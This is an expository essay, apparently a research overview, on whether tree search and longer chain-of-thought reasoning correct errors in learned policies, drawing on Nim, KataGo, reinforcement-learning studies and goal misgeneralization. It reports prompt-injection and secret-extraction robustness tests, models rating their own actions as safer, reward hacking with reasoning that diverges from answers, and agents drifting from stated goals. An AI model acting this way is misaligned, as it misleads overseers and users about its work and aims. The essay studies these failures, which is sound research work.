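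The game is hard for the network because whether a column is odd or even depends on all the heaps at once. If one heap is hidden, the rest give no information about who is winning, whereas a partly covered Go board usually still gives some. Two control experiments support this account. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table for five heaps, move accuracy rose to about 80 percent, roughly twice the network's. When they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps, which removes the need for the formula, the network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training.

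Search corrected some of the network's mistakes but not others. In a position with six heaps, the network gave its four highest priors to losing moves. The only winning move received about three of the first 1,024 visits, but its share rose to 54 percent after 65,536 visits and 99 percent after 4.2 million.

In a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the network gave a losing move a prior of 97.4 percent. The only winning move, taking seven counters from the last heap, received one of the first 65,536 visits and only about nine of 4.2 million. Zhou and Riis attribute this to the prior, but the visit counts suggest that the value estimate also contributed. The search tried the winning move within its first 64 visits, then neglected it for moves that were doing badly. None of the four moves with the highest priors won more than 12.5 percent of its simulations, so the first evaluation of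 the winning move was almost certainly very poor.

Fewer than 3,000 positions can arise from this one, so a program could solve it by checking each of them once. A standard search tree gives every order of moves its own branch, so the search can make millions of visits without solving the position. The position is one move from the start of the game, reached by taking two counters from the heap of seven. The trained network gives the correct opening move a prior of 97.9 percent, so this position would seldom have come up in its later games. Zhou and Riis call a player that wins from the normal starting position a champion, and one that finds the right move in any position an expert. Self-play rewards being a champion more directly than being an expert.

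With seven heaps the search had nothing to work with. The network's priors were nearly uniform and its values close to zero. Two of the three winning first moves received 1.15 and 0.65 percent of 4.2 million visits, less than the 2 percent that an even split among the 49 moves would have given them. (The paper appears to misprint the third move.)

These were small programs that used 50 to 100 search visits per move in training. Zhou and Riis say they didn't set out to prove that AlphaZero's method can't master Nim, and they did not test Gumbel AlphaZero or other network designs. Nim is also an extreme case, because a change of one counter can turn a win into a loss.

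### AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee Sedol's move 78

Two famous cases come from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. In the usual account, move 37 of the second game had a prior of 1 in 10,000 and AlphaGo's search chose it anyway. Just after the match, Google described the figure slightly differently, as the chance that a human would have played the move, and gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

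The two versions are probably close to each other. Google DeepMind explains that AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert games, so its policy network at least partly predicted human moves. Google Arts & Culture says the figure for move 37 came from AlphaGo's own calculations. The figures for two different moves are the same round number, which suggests that they are order-of-magnitude estimates rather than precise measurements.

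By the earlier calculation with a growing c, a move with a prior that low gets its first visit after about 286,000 visits. AlphaGo's exact settings would change the number, but a long tournament search could reach it. Bailey infers in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must then have looked very good. Bailey also notes that the 2016 program combined its value network with quick simulated games played to the end. Those simulations gave it a second evaluation of a position, which AlphaGo Zero and KataGo lack.

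Lee's move 78 was harder for AlphaGo to find in advance. While AlphaGo was choosing its own move, Lee's reply was at least one level down in the tree, where it competed with other replies for only part of the search's visits. Once Lee had played it, its prior no longer mattered, because AlphaGo could search directly from the new position. AlphaGo had been ahead and still lost, so it must also have misjudged the position or missed the right answers to the move. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, said in June 2016 that the team had fixed the weakness and that the program would now keep its advantage after move 78. Two moves that people remember for being exceptional can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

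### Which errors survive the search

Search removed 98.5 percent of the strong network's mistakes in the simple chess endings, 69 percent in the Go positions from perfect games and 37 percent in the composed Go problems. It removed only 6 percent of the weak Go network's mistakes in the composed problems. The chess tests used 400 visits and the Go tests 100, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but search seems to correct the smallest share of errors where the network makes the most.

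The errors that remain also tend to persist as the search gets longer. Both KataGo networks got one of the simplified Go positions wrong at every search length from 100 to 102,400 visits. Haque's 2021 thesis, *On the Road to Perfection?*, which has the same title as the later paper, extended the chess comparison to five pieces. Husna and Müller report that some of those endings are far too hard for even the strongest network with a deep search. Strong programs can also have basic weaknesses. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders.

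Most of these errors occur when the outcome lies many moves ahead, the margin is tiny, or the network had little relevant training. Ordinary opponents seldom steer games into such positions on purpose. If large unsafe rings are as rare as Wu estimates, then even if KataGo lost every game that contains one, its score against an otherwise equal opponent would fall from 50 percent to no lower than 49.9 percent, a loss of less than one Elo point.

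## Does longer reasoning free a language model from its first inclinations?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, first assigning a probability to every possible next token, much as a Go network assigns a prior to every legal move. Reasoning models, which developers have released since 2024, write out a long chain of thought before they answer. This lets them try several approaches and abandon the ones that fail. But every step comes from the same learned probabilities, and the model usually has to judge the steps itself. Longer reasoning helps most when the right answer already has a fair chance of appearing and something outside the model can confirm it. Otherwise, the model often settles on an answer early, and extra reasoning can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

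### How far the comparison with tree search holds

A Go program has the exact rules of the game, so it can compute the position after any move and the result of any finished game. A language model has no such simulator for most questions. If one line of its reasoning is false, the later lines build on the error. An ordinary chain of thought also keeps no count of what it has tried. Under PUCT, a neglected move's bonus grows until the search visits it, but nothing comparable raises the probability of a neglected approach in a chain of thought.

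Reasoning in words has advantages of its own. A model can run code, look up a fact, or apply a general idea that settles a question without listing cases. In some positions, the small Nim programs described above made millions of visits without settling on the winning move, whereas a model that recalls the binary rule needs only a few sums. A model can also write that a result looks wrong and start again. But how often it marks a step as wrong or uses a tool also depends on the probabilities it learned in training.

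### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more computation on a question is to ask it many times. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
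|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 6,931 |

The wait grows in proportion to 1/p, whereas PUCT's wait for a first visit grows with 1/p². But a visit takes one network evaluation, while an attempt can run to thousands of tokens. The trillion-parameter model trained in *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used an average of 6,368 tokens on the competition problems that it and four other models all solved. At that length, 6,931 attempts would take about 44 million tokens.

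Results on whole sets of problems improve more slowly than the formula suggests, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out why. On any one problem, the failure rate falls exponentially. If each attempt has an even chance, the failure rate is 0.8 percent after 7 attempts and 0.1 percent after 10. Averaged over many problems, however, earlier researchers had found that failures fall only as a power of k, roughly a · k^(−b). (Strictly, this law describes the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once most problems are solved.)

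The difference comes from the few problems with a very small p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1). It would take 99 attempts to reach 1 percent and 999 to reach 0.1 percent, and by then nearly all the remaining failures would come from problems with a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). With b = 0.5, cutting failures to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts. Their mathematics data come from running Pythia, an old family of models, on 128 problems. The proof doesn't depend on the model, but the exponent does, and newer models may have fewer problems with a tiny p.

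The formula also counts a question as solved once any attempt is right, which assumes that something can pick out the right attempt. Tests can do this for a program, and a proof checker can do it for a formal proof. Without a checker, it is common to take the most frequent answer. If the right answer has a 1 percent chance per attempt and the most common wrong answer has a 30 percent chance, a thousand attempts would produce about 10 copies of the right answer and 300 of the wrong one. More attempts would only make the wrong answer more certain to be chosen.

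### Training on a model's own attempts

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Like AlphaZero's policy target, this signal covers only what the current model tried. GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, computes its updates from differences in reward between attempts, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

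*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

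In another run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent on the training problems while pass@256 fell. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model solved almost no problem that the base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, and that the base model limits which solutions those are. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped only slightly. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, did extend what the model could solve.

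At large k, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right answer 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 questions and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. This suggests that most of the base model's successes came from valid reasoning, but the AIME sample is tiny.

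Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, counted the questions that models gained or lost the ability to solve after reinforcement learning, mostly with more than a thousand attempts at each. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 questions that its base model never had, and failed on 175 that the base model had solved, about 7 percent of the base model's total. Chance affects which rarely solved questions a model gets right, but it should produce about as many gains as losses. The effect was much smaller in larger models. One with 14 billion parameters gained 8 questions and lost 23 out of almost 3,000.

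These studies mostly used models from the Qwen2.5 generation, which newer ones have since replaced. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for the results in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, arguing that a falling pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. Training typically uses eight attempts per problem. If one is right, the estimated chance of success per attempt is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model writes, which can put other problems out of reach.

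When Chen and colleagues extended a run from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems, single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. They then changed the training to favour problems with few or no successes. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, their method makes those attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for approaches the model hasn't tried. The table compares the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 2024 model.

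| Training | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Favouring unsolved problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The changed training kept most of the gain on single attempts without the loss at 256 attempts. It is weaker evidence that the model learned to solve new problems, because AIME 2025 has 30 problems and the gain over the base model is only three of them. Chen and colleagues also found that some problems with no success in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. But a problem with a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 77 percent chance of going unsolved in 256, so the base model could probably have solved some of them with more attempts.

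*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) places the losses on problems at the edge of a base model's ability, where correct attempts are rare, and argues that training can commit a model to a wrong approach before it has sampled the right one. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, eight attempts include a success only about 8 percent of the time. A Go move disappears in much the same way when its prior halves in every round because the search never reaches it.

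The largest experiment suggests that both sides are partly right. In Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 (the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts) rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They describe this as an initial phase of discovery followed by a longer phase of sharpening. Their model reached 89 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 72 percent for a model a tenth the size that had trained for longer, so a stronger base model raises the limit.

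Sharpening can also lead to discovery. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps it needs. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time, it succeeds in about 0.08 percent of attempts. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds in 12 percent, about 150 times as often. Training on easier problems can therefore bring within reach a harder one that uses the same kinds of steps.

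### A chain of thought often settles early

Each step in a chain of thought builds on the steps before it, so reasoning for longer differs from making more independent attempts. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 65 percent of the time. But if a bad first step determines the rest of the chain, reasoning for ten times as long may leave the chance of success close to 10 percent.

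*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first reasoning step has the greatest effect on the conclusion in models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly several families of models favoured each answer after each step. The models typically moved from passing guesses to one stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of accuracy.

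Some decisions come before any written reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations to predict whether a model would call an outside tool. In some cases it predicted this accurately before the reasoning began. Altering the activations to push the decision the other way flipped between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

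Committing early to an answer isn't always a fault, since an easy question may need no further thought. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier tasks, such as multiple-choice exam questions, the final answer could be read from a model's internals early in its reasoning, but much less so on harder tasks. Reasoning therefore seems to contribute more when the model has no ready answer.

### Reasoning past the right answer

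*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning, peaks, and then falls. Recent models still show this pattern. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026) tested six models on four groups of benchmarks, sampling answers repeatedly at successive points in the reasoning. All six kept reasoning past the point where they were most accurate, and by the end their accuracy had fallen by between 5.6 and 13.4 percentage points. The true loss is probably somewhat smaller, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the real peak. Most late steps did not change accuracy, but of those that did, a larger share lowered it than earlier in the reasoning.

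*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that is only wasteful from reasoning that is harmful, and notes that models may change a correct intermediate answer to a wrong one. A chain of thought is more prone to this error than a tree search. AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, so one bad evaluation late in the search has little effect, whereas a reasoning model normally gives the last answer it reached.

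Reasoning can also change direction too often. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites an experiment in which models used 225 percent more tokens and switched between lines of thought 418 percent more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. The models seem to have searched too broadly and too shallowly, although hard questions would produce longer reasoning and more mistakes anyway.

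Longer reasoning may do the most harm on questions with no definite answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models recognised such questions 77.1 percent of the time when they answered directly and 62.1 percent when the prompt asked for the longest reasoning. On questions with a definite answer, accuracy changed by less than 2 points. The drop in recognition may occur because longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to build a case for some answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning grows, but they were constructed to have this effect, so the results don't show how common such tasks are.

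### Correcting its own errors

Longer reasoning can help a model fix a mistake only if the model notices it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested this by presenting the same error to models either as part of their own output or as someone else's work. Models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they corrected in someone else's work. The measured rate of this "self-correction blind spot" was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, both since replaced.

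*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind spot rate of 64.5 percent across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3 percent, which would bring the average down to about 7 percent. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct these errors, but they gave a low probability to the words that begin a correction. This resembles a Go program with a sound value estimate and a poor prior, which only needs to try the neglected move to correct its choice.

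The same remedy can't correct a mistake that the model would also accept from someone else. Such a mistake resembles KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones, where more search kept returning the same wrong evaluation.

Models can also be too generous when they grade themselves. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own actions as safer and more correct than identical content not marked as their own, especially when they wrote and rated an action in the same turn. But in a test of merchant risk assessment, *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 scored their own explanations below the consensus of the other models, while some other models overrated theirs.

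### Longer reasoning under attack

KataGo's attacker kept winning against long searches, and researchers have asked whether longer reasoning protects language models any better. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models that OpenAI has since replaced. In some tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite text an attacker had inserted to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing misleading instructions. The researchers did not train the models against these attacks and varied only how long the models reasoned.

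In many of the tests, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose at first, because a model needs some computation even to follow the attacker's instructions. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help with requests for harmful information, where the rules leave room for interpretation and attackers kept finding wordings that didn't clearly break them.

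In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They made each model reason for a set length, between 100 and 16,000 tokens, by cutting its reasoning off or forcing it to continue. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75 percent of inserted instructions, up from about 35 percent, and protected a secret in about 80 percent of cases, up from about 60 percent. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

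The researchers attribute the gain on inserted instructions to a prompt that told the model not to follow them. Longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to apply a rule it had already been given. KataGo had no such rule for recognizing that a ring of stones was in danger.

The benefit of longer reasoning reversed when the researchers also counted what the models wrote in their reasoning. One model's resistance to inserted instructions fell from about 90 percent with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20 percent with 16,000. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write something it shouldn't, which explains the direction of the change. If every token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting such text, the chance that it appears somewhere is 1 percent after 100 tokens and 80 percent after 16,000. The final answer may still be safe, so how much this matters depends on whether an attacker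 can read the reasoning or the model can act through tools before it finishes.

A model's training also affects how much it gains from reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation added more robustness to models that were already more robust. It predicts larger gains when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, and recommends training on some attacks first so that later reasoning has more effect. Similarly, in the chess endings above, search removed a larger share of the strong network's mistakes than of the weak one's.

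### Reaching answers that a model almost never gives at once

The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from tasks with an outside checker. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles in *The Invisible Leash*, the base model solved 12 percent in one attempt and all of them within 2,048. Chen and colleagues' base model solved 28.5 percent of OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with one attempt and 78.5 percent with 256. The base models could already produce these correct answers, and a checker can pick them out if there is enough compute for the attempts.

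Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, went further by testing problems that a model had never solved. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about factories that sort robots by the coloured symbols they carry, into a new programming language that could not have appeared in any model's training data. On one family of puzzles, the small model Qwen3-4B found no complete solution in 128 attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because every attempt received the same reward of zero.

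The researchers changed the reward in two stages:

1. They first gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 training steps and then stalled, with complete solutions still extremely rare.
2. They then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps fewer than 1 percent of attempts succeeded, and then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent.

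Partial credit helped this model roughly as the human variations helped KataGo on Igo Hatsuyoron 120. It directed training towards a region where the model's own attempts almost never succeeded, until some began to succeed. In a similar case, *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a base model that reads images solved none of the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, and that after reinforcement learning it solved about 10 percent of mazes with two turns.

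These gains came from further training on closely related problems, so they don't show that the original models could have found the solutions by reasoning for longer. Sun and colleagues also tested whether such skills carry over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. Trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations of skills, but mostly failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a starting position from which the ball repeats the same path forever.

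## Can deliberation recover the reason behind a learned preference?

A model that reasons may need to recheck its preferences as well as its answers. Some things, such as the key to a chest, are worth having only for what they lead to. The means-ends link is the connection between such a thing and the end that makes it worth having. Training can teach an agent to want keys without storing this link, so the agent may keep collecting keys when there is nothing left to open. Deliberation can rebuild the link if it follows the consequences as far as an outcome and scores that outcome by something other than the learned preference. If it scores the outcome by the learned preference, further deliberation tends to confirm that preference.

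### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built this situation into a video game, following a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches, and it uses up a key each time it opens a chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key soon led to a reward. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

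In the test, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display in the corner of the screen, leaving chests unopened. The researchers describe what it had learned as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one that training rewarded.

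Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the test to measure how much varied training would prevent this. Their ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. The agent still learned the wrong goal until mazes of the test kind made up about 10 percent of training. They also prove that a small share may not be enough. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that fails completely on 1 percent of its mazes loses only 0.01 of its average score, so training that ends within 0.01 of the best result can settle on such an agent.

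Language models can learn unnecessary habits of the same kind. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes how Gopher, a DeepMind model, learned from a few examples to evaluate expressions with the user's help and then asked redundant questions.

### What a search can do about the extra key

The maze agents acted on their networks' immediate output, without search. To see what search would change, suppose an agent holds one key and the last chest is 20 steps away. A second key lies 5 steps in the opposite direction, so fetching it first would bring the agent to the chest after 30 steps. Opening the chest earns 1 and ends the game, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount of 0.99. Going straight to the chest is worth 0.99^20, or 0.82, and the detour is worth 0.99^30, or 0.74.

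Now suppose the agent's learned value is correct except that it adds 0.5 for a surplus key, a bonus left over from mazes where every key opened a chest. The table compares the two plans when the search stops after a given number of steps and uses the learned value from there.

| Steps searched | Straight to the chest | Detour to the second key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
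| 29 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

After ten steps, the learned value is multiplied by 0.99^10, or 0.90, when it returns to the root. The error of 0.5 shrinks to 0.45, a reduction of only a tenth. Halving it would take 69 steps. At step 30, the search reaches the chest on both plans, so the real reward replaces the learned value and shows that the second key is worth nothing.

Thirty steps are enough only if the agent compares just these two plans. A search over all moves would also find a plan that takes the second key, walks up to the chest and leaves it closed until the search ends. The learned value rates that position at 1.49, so the plan beats opening the chest until the search is 60 steps deep. The search therefore has to reach the end of every plan that the learned value overrates, or go deep enough for the discount to shrink the error. A time limit on the game would help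 by giving every plan an end that the search could reach.

Researchers in control theory have worked out how such errors add up over a whole run. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the basic scheme, in which a program looks H steps ahead and then applies an estimate discounted by γ^H, where γ is the discount. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) proves that if the learned value is never wrong by more than ε, the total loss compared with perfect play is at most

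2γ^H ε / (1 − γ^H)

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends this to a program with an imperfect simulator and an imperfect search:

(2 / (1 − γ^H)) · (C + ε_p / 2 + γ^H ε)

C is the damage from simulation errors, and ε_p is how far the search falls short of the best plan it could have found. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) writes out C, which contains terms that grow with each additional step of lookahead. The next table assumes a discount of 0.99, an ε of 1, rewards of at most 1 per step and a search that always finds the best plan. The last column also assumes that the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.1 percentage points.

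| Depth H | Share of the error that returns to the root | Largest possible loss, exact simulator | Largest possible loss, slightly wrong simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 198 | 218 |
| 10 | 90% | 19 | 39 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.2 | 21 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.1 | 20 |

A ten-step search removes only 10% of the error from a single decision, but it cuts the bound on total loss by about 90%, because the bound counts the error once every ten steps instead of at every step. A short search may therefore help more over a whole run than its effect at the root suggests. Actual losses are usually much smaller than these bounds, and the bounds in the first row are uninformative because no agent in this setting can lose more than 100. As the search gets longer, the bound falls towards zero with an exact simulator but levels off at about 20 with a slightly wrong one, because longer simulations accumulate more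 errors.

AlphaZero does not discount future rewards, so an error in evaluating a position does not shrink with the position's depth in the search tree. Only averaging with the evaluations of other positions, or searching to the end of the game, reduces it.

### When the preference becomes the reward

The formulas above assume that the program collects the true reward for the steps it simulates, so they have no term for error in the reward. This assumption may be false for agents that learn their goals from people.

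Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, begin with an assistant that watches a woman named Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant can't tell from her choice alone whether she enjoys vegetables more or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case it should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

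A common way to learn a reward from such choices assumes that people pick whichever of two short stretches of behaviour contains more reward, but people also consider what each stretch leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the comparisons cover single steps and connect all the situations, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each situation, up to a constant. The key then earns a reward of its own, and the learned reward contains no information that the key opens anything.

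The main example shows how much damage this can do. An agent waits in a common state, which it leaves with a small probability at each step. It then passes through a middle state that costs 1 per step, reaches an end state that pays a large reward M, and returns to the common state. With M = 100 and a 1 percent chance of leaving the common state at each step, one round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. The agent can also stay in the middle state indefinitely.

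Suppose the learned reward gives a little over 1 for each step in the middle state, because passing through it leads to the 100. Staying there forever then yields more learned reward per step than going round, so the agent stays and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Mixing slightly more than 2 percent of long-run value into the true reward is enough to cause this.

More planning makes this agent worse. A planner with an exact simulator and unlimited depth would be certain to find the plan of staying put, whereas a careless one might reach the end state by accident. The researchers state that the example requires an end that is hard to revisit and a means that is easy to revisit. They expect the problem in many realistic settings but prove it only for this one.

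### The argument from Go

KataGo's failures seem to bear on agents like these. The argument has five steps:

1. The rules of Go fix the end, which is to finish with more points than the opponent.
2. The program can simulate any sequence of moves exactly.
3. It can search a very large number of positions before it moves.
4. In some positions it still fails to correct what its network has learned.
5. An agent that has learned its ends as well has less to check itself against, so its deliberation should fail in more ways.

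Tseng and colleagues support the first four steps. They chose Go because it seemed especially favourable for building a robust program, where play is far above human level and an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves. They conclude from their failure to build one that robustness will be hard to achieve elsewhere too. The step to learned ends goes beyond what they claim.

The rules do fix the end, but a search applies them only when it reaches a finished game, which rarely happens from a mid-game position. During play, the program therefore mostly checks its preferences against its own value estimates. The fixed end has most of its effect in training, where every game has a result. So when KataGo chooses a move, it is closer to an agent with learned ends than the argument suggests. This makes Go a better comparison, but it also narrows the difference that the argument's final step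 relies on.

KataGo simulated the game exactly, so its failures did not come from mistaking what a move would do to the board. An agent that has to guess the effects of its actions would add simulation errors to the failures seen in Go. Some agents do have an exact environment, though, such as a language model writing a program that either passes its tests or fails them.

Even the billion-visit KataGo searches that failed may never have followed the attack through to the capture. These failures show what happens when a search stops short of the outcome, but they don't show that deliberation fails after reaching it. In Go there is no reason to think it would, because the rules then determine the result.

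Search fails to correct the learned policy mostly in positions that are rare in ordinary play, but the missing idea can be simple. For example, Tseng and colleagues point out that amateurs readily learn to recognise rings.

The final step holds when comparing similar agents. If KataGo lost its rules and its exact simulator, it could still fail in all the ways it fails now, and it could also pursue the wrong goal. This doesn't mean that language models fail more often than KataGo, because they have resources that it lacks.

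### An attacker found the failures

An attacker caused KataGo's worst failures, so those failures are weak evidence of how often search fails in ordinary use. But mistakes also survived long searches in the Nim and Go endgame tests, which involved no attacker.

The objection is weaker still for learned goals. In the keys-and-chests game, the researchers changed the ratio of keys to chests without attacking the agent, and a similar change could happen in any deployment. A preference that stood in for the real goal during training can go wrong once the circumstances that linked the two change.

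### Go programs cannot reflect in general terms

KataGo can compare only particular continuations, but a person or a language model can ask what keys are for and conclude, without simulating any steps, that a key isn't needed when there is no chest. This is a serious objection, and the evidence supports it in simple cases.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B text versions of small mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs and picked up the useless key in only 17 percent. The keys-and-chests agent, by contrast, routinely collected keys it didn't need.

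Some attraction to the key remained. In the mazes without a door, only about 3 percent of the model's moves were suboptimal, but 75 percent of those went towards the key. In another set of mazes, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3 percent of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in identical mazes without a key (71.4 percent against 75.5 percent).

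A model can also work out the right conclusion and not act on it. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) measures how often models trained with rewards for a particular answer letter select that letter while their reasoning supports the correct answer. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found a milder mismatch in GPT-4o, an older model. Values such as achievement and power often came up in its reasoning but had no effect on its reply, while values such as security usually affected it.

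General reflection can therefore recover a reason that a Go search would miss. The objection holds for models with no strong trained preference to the contrary.

### An explicit goal might restore the link

If the agent's instructions say that only chests count, it can check each key against those instructions. This works fairly well when both the end and the means come from the instructions. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, agents managed investments with the goal of minimising emissions, while profit served as an instrumental or competing goal. All the agents drifted further from their main goal after longer instrumental phases, though by very different amounts. Part of the drift was a failure to sell stocks that suited the instrumental goal, much like keeping surplus keys.

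In a similar simulation, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer models did better, mostly keeping to their stated goal under pressure. But when their context included the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often continued its drift instead of correcting it.

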